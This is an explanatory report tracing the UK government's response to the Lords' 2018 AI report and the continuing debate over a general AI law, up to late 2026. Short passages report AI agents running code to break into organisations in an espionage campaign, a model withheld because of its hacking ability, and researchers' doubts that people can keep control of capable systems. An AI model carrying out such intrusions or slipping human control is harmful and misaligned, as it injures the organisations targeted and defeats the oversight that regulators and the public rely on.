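The 2018 report asked the government to hold a global summit in London by the end of 2019, where governments, companies, academics and civil society would meet "on as equal a footing as possible" to develop a common framework for ethical AI. The deadline passed without a summit. When Lord McFall asked about it in 2020, Solloway told him about London Tech Week, an annual industry event.

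Rishi Sunak's government held a world summit on AI at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, nearly four years later than the committee had proposed. Its purpose was also different, as it dealt with the safety of the most advanced models, including the risks that people might misuse them to make weapons or lose control of them. The invited guests included ministers from China and the United States, the leading AI companies, and some academics and campaigners, but they did not take part on very equal terms. More than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress (TUC), signed a letter complaining that the summit had marginalised workers and the communities AI affects most. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration on risks, which fell well short of the common framework the committee had recommended.

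The committee wanted a national policy framework for AI and clarity about which Cabinet minister was responsible for it, but it set no deadline for the framework. The 2021 strategy provided a framework of sorts. No single minister was responsible until February 2023, when Sunak created a Department for Science, Innovation and Technology with its own secretary of state.

Andy Burnham's new government abolished the department in July 2026, a little over three years after its creation, according to Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026). Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, called this short-termism because the hard work of setting up the department had only just finished.

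According to the UK Government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, the public sector's use of AI, and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government leads the strategy. Online safety moved to the culture department, and science to an enlarged business department. Kanishka Narayan, previously a junior minister in the abolished department, became Minister for Artificial Intelligence, a joint post in the Cabinet Office and the business department. Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* reported that he attends cabinet. This is close to what the committee wanted in 2018, though he works across two departments and heads neither.

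The committee asked the government to report every year on its AI policies and on progress with the recommendations. Ministers replied in 2018 that the usual arrangements for the Industrial Strategy would be enough, but they dropped that strategy in March 2021. Lord McFall had asked how Parliament would learn what happened to £200 million for training AI researchers. Solloway answered that the funding body could supply figures on request but did not report them routinely. The fullest account of the recommendations that Parliament received was a letter Solloway wrote at a committee's request.

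The committee asked for a framework for NHS data by the end of 2018, including guidance on anonymising data, on its value and on patients' right to opt out. The government delivered much of this, but late and in stages. In September 2018 it published a voluntary code of conduct for companies that make health technology. Guiding principles for hospitals followed in July 2019. They required any deal that gives a company access to data to have an explicit aim of benefiting patients and the NHS, and to give the NHS a fair share of the benefits. In August 2020 officials were still writing the framework explaining what counted as a fair share, and had tested it on citizens' juries.

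Ministers had announced the National Retraining Scheme in the 2017 Budget, and the committee wanted industry to match the government's money. In its June 2018 reply, the government promised an "ambitious, far-reaching programme" and a partnership with the CBI and the TUC, but did not settle how the scheme would be funded. In October 2020 the education department folded the scheme into its National Skills Fund. The 2021 reply mentions the fund and its £2.5 billion, but not the scheme.

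**Visas.** The government had already decided to double the number of visas for people of exceptional talent to 2,000 a year. The committee thought this would not help companies hire the ordinary developers they needed, and suggested adding machine learning to the list of shortage occupations, for which employers could more easily sponsor skilled workers from abroad. Ministers cited the 2,000 visas again and ignored the suggestion. In October 2019, on the advice of its Migration Advisory Committee, the Home Office added programmers and software developers to the list, which it abolished in 2024.

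An uncapped Global Talent visa for the most qualified people replaced the exceptional talent route in February 2020. In their reply of February 2021, ministers described the visa as about to open, apparently because they had reused the wording of the original announcement. They also quoted a survey in which 44% of AI researchers called immigration rules a serious problem for working in the United Kingdom, compared with nearly 70% for the United States.

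The table shows what had become of some smaller requests by August 2020, using the replies of the UK Government and Solloway.

| Request in the 2018 report | Position by August 2020 |
|---|---|
| A fund for tools that audit training data, open to applications by spring 2019 | No such fund; £33.7 million for research on trustworthy autonomous systems |
| Conversion courses of three to six months for graduates of other subjects | Master's-level conversion courses with 2,500 places, due to start that autumn |
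| Guidance to help small technology firms use the apprenticeship levy | A promise of clear guidance; 910 apprenticeships in 2018–19 paid for by transfers between employers, in all sectors |
| Coverage of AI in the Social Mobility Commission's yearly report | The Commission was "actively considering" it |
| Digital NHS records in consistent formats by 2022 | Shared care records planned for the whole country by 2024 |

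### The end of the new AI bodies

The committee had divided its proposals among four organisations, three of which no longer exist under their original names. The AI Council disbanded in 2023. In February 2024 ministers dropped the name "Office for AI" and absorbed its staff into the science department, explaining that AI had become central to the whole department. They also renamed the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. They could do this without asking Parliament because the centre had never received the statutory basis that the government planned for it in 2017. The fourth organisation, the Alan Turing Institute, outlasted the others. It is older than the plan and is not part of a ministry.

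This mattered because no other body was responsible for most of the recommendations. For example, the request that the Office for AI coordinate the other bodies every quarter lapsed, without anyone withdrawing it, when the Office no longer existed and there was little left to coordinate.

### What the committee probably caused

The government would have done much of what it did in these years without the committee's report. Ministers had announced the new bodies, the retraining scheme and the extra visas before the committee reported. The Sector Deal followed the report within days, too soon to be a response, and ministers presented it as carrying out the Hall-Pesenti Review. That review had also proposed one-year conversion degrees, which were closer to what students got than the committee's short courses. It had recommended that the Information Commissioner's Office and the Turing Institute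 write their guidance on explaining AI decisions.

In other cases the committee was one of several bodies pressing for change. The NHS principles of 2019 address its complaint about hospitals making bad bargains, but the Information Commissioner's ruling on the Royal Free had already embarrassed the health department. The Liaison Committee called for a national AI strategy in December 2020, and the AI Council did so a few weeks later. In their reply ministers mentioned only the Council's version, which may mean that it carried more weight or just that they preferred to agree with their own advisers. Published replies and speeches cannot settle this, because ministers have an interest in presenting ideas as their own. Lord Higgins's complaint about the Budget that used his committee's ideas suggests that they do not always say where a policy came from.

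The committee's influence is easiest to see inside Parliament. Its work led to the follow-up, which required Solloway to state in writing how often the AI Council had met. The 2018 report also said that autonomous weapons deserved a separate, full inquiry, which the members had not had time to conduct. In the November debate, Lord Browne asked the House to proceed directly to that inquiry. The Lords appointed a committee on AI in weapon systems in January 2023, a little over four years after the debate.

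## The advice against a general AI law, from 2018 to 2026

In 2018, the committee concluded that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate." Ministers agreed, and as of December 2026 Britain still has no general AI law. The committee's chairman and Lord Holmes, another member, now want Parliament to pass one. Their position is consistent with the 2018 advice, because that advice was for a particular moment and came with requests that governments largely failed to meet.

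### The argument of 2018

According to the House of Lords report, some witnesses thought existing law was enough, some wanted immediate action, and some preferred a slow, staged approach. The committee favoured caution for four reasons.

Most AI is part of a product or service that the law already covers, as Robert Fisher and his colleagues at the University of Edinburgh pointed out. Bradley Love of the Alan Turing Institute added that laws on faulty products and computer viruses already existed. A bank has to obey data protection and equality law whether a neural network or a clerk refuses a loan. The argument works well for banks and hospitals, which have strong regulators, but less well for recruitment, where an employer can use software to reject applicants and no regulator oversees hiring as a whole.

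AI is also too varied for one set of rules. The law professor Chris Reed called it "inappropriate and impossible" to attempt a regime for all of it. Jerry Fishenden of the University of Surrey warned that companies could escape an AI law by no longer calling their products AI. That is a good objection to a law that depends on the label, but it is weaker against a law based on how software affects people. The committee had itself proposed such a test when it demanded explanations from any system with a substantial impact on someone's life.

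The law firm Kemp Little said that detailed legislation on technology can be almost out of date by the time Parliament passes it. The EU's experience partly supports this. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, though they managed to do so. Love feared that British companies would become less competitive, and Joseph Reger of Fujitsu told members that AI needed no regulation "because it is a competitive race". Competition explains why companies want to move fast, but it has no bearing on whether their products are safe.

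Finally, few witnesses could say what law they wanted. This is the weakest of the four grounds, because the call for evidence included only a general question about regulation, among many others, and few witnesses were likely to propose detailed legislation in reply.

Other witnesses argued for regulation. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics wanted action at once because nobody could guarantee that algorithms were unbiased. Bristows, a law firm, pointed to aviation, where strict rules make people more willing to fly. ORBIT, a group that promotes responsible research in computing, accepted that AI was too volatile for ordinary legislation and concluded that Britain therefore needed a regulator that could develop and enforce standards as the technology changed. Big Brother Watch also wanted a supervisory body with the legal and technical skill to examine algorithms, but the Open Rights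 Group, another campaign group, feared that a new regulator would overlap with many others and preferred to train the existing ones.

ORBIT makes the best of these arguments, because it starts from the same premise as Kemp Little and reaches the opposite conclusion. The committee answered this argument only indirectly, by describing the planned Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as a possible blueprint for a regulator.

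Relying on existing regulators makes sense only if they can do the work. The committee therefore asked the Office for AI and the Centre to look for gaps in the law, and wanted the National Audit Office to advise on whether regulators, above all the ICO, had enough money. The information commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, had said that her office's preparations for new data protection law felt "a little like changing a tyre on a moving car". Money was still the main complaint in February 2026, when regulators warned at a parliamentary hearing that legal powers alone would not be enough, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. By then at least 13 regulators had responsibilities for AI.

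### Who is liable when AI causes harm

The committee was less confident about liability. If software misses a tumour on a patient's scan, the patient generally has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that the harm was foreseeable to win a negligence claim. Kemp Little said AI challenged both ideas, because it can be hard to find out how a system reached its result.

Reed was relaxed about this because, he said, there is always a person using the algorithm, so courts would always find somebody liable or not liable. But he admitted that a case could become "horribly expensive, slow, and very difficult" if the designers were abroad. Karen Yeung, then a law professor at King's College London, replied that by the time a court had found a solution, "somebody will have been harmed already". Manufacturers also disagreed. Mark Taylor of Dyson did not expect his company's products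 to fall outside existing law, but Reger, who opposed regulating the technology, wanted new definitions of liability very soon.

The members could not tell who was right. They asked the Law Commission to examine the question "as soon as possible" and to set out at least clear principles for accountability and intelligibility.

The Law Commission dealt with cars first. Ministers had already asked it to review the law on self-driving vehicles, and it reported jointly with its Scottish counterpart in January 2022. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 followed, making the company behind a self-driving system, rather than the person in the driving seat, legally responsible for how the car drives itself. In July 2025, more than seven years after the committee's request, the commission published a discussion paper on AI in general. The paper made no recommendations, but it described possible "liability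 gaps", in which no person or company is legally responsible for harm that an AI system causes. It also discussed giving some systems legal personality, which witnesses had raised in 2017. The commission has since taken on a review of product liability.

In 2024 a Lords committee studying large language models called for a legal review of liability, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. The House had already asked for one in 2018.

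### The judgement on general AI

The committee's advice on regulation also depended on its view of the technology. The committee wrote that there had been "little to no progress" towards general AI, and that the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. It cited one written submission, by the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, for the statement about progress.

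The judgement rested on more than that footnote. Every system the members saw did one kind of job, such as playing an arcade game or marking up a scan. Several witnesses complained that talk of superintelligence distracted people from existing problems, and the field had learned from two AI winters to distrust large promises. A committee member quoted in SCL's *AI* said the committee's conclusions reflected neither "the school of Elon Musk" nor blind optimism. Within days of the report, the Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018) complained that the committee had left out the danger from superintelligent machines.

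The judgement was reasonable in April 2018 but quickly went out of date. In June 2017, the month the House appointed the committee, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI released its first GPT model two months after the committee reported. In May 2022 Lord Clement-Jones told the House about Gato, a DeepMind system that could do 604 tasks.

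"Little to no progress" is wrong as a description of late 2026. METR, a research group that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, succeeding half the time. The same models write essays, analyse data and solve research problems in mathematics. People still dispute whether this amounts to general AI in the committee's sense, but the dispute matters less for regulation than it seems. Relying on sector regulators was easy to justify when each system had one use and so belonged to one sector. A general-purpose model can give medical advice, draft contracts and write code to attack computer networks, and no sector regulator is responsible for the model itself.

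The word "mundane" has held up better, because many of the harms people complain of in 2026 are the ordinary kind the committee had in mind, such as unfair rejections and intrusive surveillance. The committee also warned that criminals might use AI to automate cyber-attacks, but it did not anticipate systems that carry out much of an attack themselves, or a company withholding a general-purpose model because of how well it hacks. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview for this reason in April 2026, giving it only to selected organisations. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, told the House that the UK's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside America with access for safety testing (Hansard (2026)).

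### From the 2020 report to a promised law

In 2020 the House of Lords Liaison Committee repeated the earlier advice, concluding that cross-cutting legislation could not currently deal with the challenges of AI. Its witnesses saw no need to rush. The law firm CMS said it was not entirely clear what evidence supported the committee's conclusion. The committee did worry about gaps in the law on facial recognition and on social media companies' use of AI, and found that some regulators knew too little about the technology. It wanted the ICO to develop a training course for other regulators by July 2021.

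The government's white paper of March 2023 turned this advice into policy. Existing regulators would apply five principles within their own powers, with some central support. There would be no new regulator and, at first, no new law, though ministers expected they might later place a legal duty on regulators to have regard to the principles. Ministers wanted to avoid "unnecessary blanket rules", a phrase quoted in Wiggin's *AI Governance* that closely echoes the Lords committee. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute told a parliamentary committee that he saw the choice as between existing regulators and a new body, rather than between sector rules and general ones. This correction is useful because one existing regulator, the ICO, already covers every sector.

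The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee endorsed the approach in May 2024, according to its *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. It also wanted the next government to report every quarter on whether its criteria for legislating had been met, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. Such reports would have filled a gap in the 2018 advice, in which the Lords committee advised against a general AI law "at this stage" without saying how to tell when that stage had ended.

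Labour won the election that July and promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. The rules would have been much narrower than a general AI law, and would have filled the gap that general-purpose models had opened. No bill followed, and the promise was missing from the King's Speech of May 2026.

### What Lord Holmes and Lord Clement-Jones now want

Lord Holmes introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023. It passed the Lords but fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election, and he introduced it again in March 2025. The bill would create an AI Authority and write into law a set of principles that the Authority must have regard to (Holmes 2025, *AI Regulation Report*). The Authority would leave existing regulators in place, so the bill is less of a reversal of the advice he signed in 2018 than it sounds. Its main tasks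 would be to make sure those regulators took account of AI, align their approaches and look for gaps. The 2018 report had given much of that work to the Office for AI.

On 4 June 2026 he opened a Lords debate on the case for a cross-sector bill. He said that AI was rejecting young people for jobs without their knowledge, and that they would have little redress even if they knew. He argued that a country did not have to choose between regulation and innovation, and gave telecommunications as an industry that had grown because of good regulation. Most speakers wanted some new law but disagreed about which, as the table shows.

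| Speaker | Proposal on 4 June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Lord Holmes | A cross-sector law based on principles, with AI officers in businesses and labelling to protect creators |
| Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd | One set of principles, adjusted for each sector, and preferably a single regulator |
| Lord Harper | A short law requiring existing regulators to adopt common principles, with no single AI regulator |
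| Lord Tarassenko | An independent AI Security Institute with a basis in statute |
| Baroness Harding | A commission like the Warnock committee, whose work in the 1980s led to the law on embryology |
| Lord Young of Acton | No cross-sector regulator; common rules agreed with trading partners, beginning with the United States |

Lord Young objected that regulation favours large companies, which can afford compliance departments, over new ones. He also thought Anthropic's decision to submit Mythos for testing showed that companies have commercial reasons to be safe. Lord Watson drew the opposite conclusion from the same case, since a company more interested in profit might have released the model. Both argued from one company's choice, which is weak evidence for either view.

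Lord Clement-Jones's position has changed in steps. In *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report)*, the debate on the 2020 report, Lord Clement-Jones (2022) recalled the 2018 advice without disowning it. But he now thought "some horizontality" was necessary, particularly for accountability and transparency, and wanted regulation to include standards for risk assessment, audit and monitoring. One reason was that the EU's AI Act would apply to British companies selling in the EU, so they would have to meet some of its requirements anyway.

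In September 2024 he introduced a bill of his own on automated decisions by public authorities. The bill, which did not become law, would have required them to assess a system's likely effects before using it, publish information about it and give people a way to challenge its decisions. It addressed the committee's earlier concern with intelligibility, but did not cover private companies, such as the bank in the loan example.

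By January 2026 Lord Clement-Jones was asking for much more. He had signed the AI Red Lines call, an appeal to governments to agree on things that AI must never do. In *AI Systems*, Lord Clement-Jones (2026) told the House that "we need binding legislation with clear mandates, not advisory powers", and that it had to come before general AI or superintelligence. He wanted rules on risk management, design, testing and monitoring to be based on international technical standards. He also wanted the legal concept of safety to cover financial, social and psychological harm as well as physical injury. In June he asked ministers for a cross-sector framework.

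He argued that AI had begun to act on its own, citing a large espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which AI agents ran code to break into organisations. He also said that leading researchers doubted that people could keep control of more capable systems, that voluntary measures were failing, and that the EU, South Korea and China had moved ahead. In June he added that 89% of the public supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. The poll shows that a law would be popular, but not whether it would work.

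He interrupted the minister, Lord Leong, to ask whether regulating only the use of AI was "giving a free pass to general AI developers". Lord Leong replied that AI has several layers, including infrastructure, data and models, and that the government was still finding out which of them to regulate.

### The Joint Committee on Human Rights

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, agreed with Lord Clement-Jones in that exchange. After ten oral evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions, its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinated the many regulators. Its examples of harm included sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affected ethnic minorities, and software that flagged workers for discipline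 without reasonable cause.

The committee's finding on liability goes furthest beyond the 2018 report. It found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. These organisations are often smaller and less able to discover what might go wrong. In the example of the missed tumour, the hospital could end up responsible for a fault that only the software company could have found. The committee's special adviser, Karen Yeung, had warned the Lords about liability in 2017.

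The human rights committee called for an AI bill, a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses, and risk-based rules for the rest. These proposals answer the old complaint that nobody could say what law they wanted. A human rights committee was likely to look for gaps in the protection of rights, and it could not measure what its proposals would cost. But its finding about coordination is hard to dispute, given that the Office for AI had closed. The government had two months to reply and had not done so by 17 November.

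### The case for waiting

Ministers' main argument has hardly changed since 2018. Baroness Lloyd told the Lords in June that AI is a general-purpose technology, so the state should regulate most of it at the point of use, through regulators who understand their own industries. In January the government had asked 19 regulators to publish plans for enabling safe innovation with AI. It also planned a bill to let companies test new products under relaxed rules. Lord Holmes asked what happens in a field with no competent regulator, and how people could expect consistent treatment. Baroness Lloyd answered only the second question, saying that consistency is not always the most important aim because an energy regulator may have to consider carbon emissions while another thinks mainly about consumers (Hansard).

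That is a fair defence of sector rules, which most of the peers who wanted a law would have kept, but it does not answer the objection about developers. If one fault in a model affects banks, hospitals and schools at once, asking 19 regulators to deal with the effects separately is slow, and none of them can make the developer correct the fault for everyone.

In July 2026 the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The delay gives ministers some support, because a government that had copied the AI Act would now have to decide whether to postpone its own duties too. But the EU has not repealed those duties, and its rules for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The delay therefore supports Kemp Little's warning about detailed rules more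 than it supports having no rules for developers.

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, intends to put international agreement on AI ahead of a dedicated British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He told the UN in September that Britain could be an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles on the most advanced AI (Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems (the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)). His proposed "Manchester Compact" would call for human intervention, reports of incidents and independent safety checks (EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026)). He intends to pursue it through Britain's presidency of the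 G20 in 2027 (Business Quarter, 2026).

The Lords committee reasoned similarly in 2018, when it wrote that whatever Britain decided for itself would "ultimately be for naught" if the rest of the world went another way. Most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese. But hours before Burnham spoke at the UN, President Trump had told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence. If a British bill has to wait for a G20 agreement, American opposition could delay it. Britain also does not need foreign consent to protect workers from unfair discipline by software, or to decide who pays when AI misses a tumour.

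The government has not been entirely consistent about waiting, either. Wingate (2026) reported in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* that in September it had yet to sign a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to remain under human control. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described ministers as struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. In October, ministers proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.
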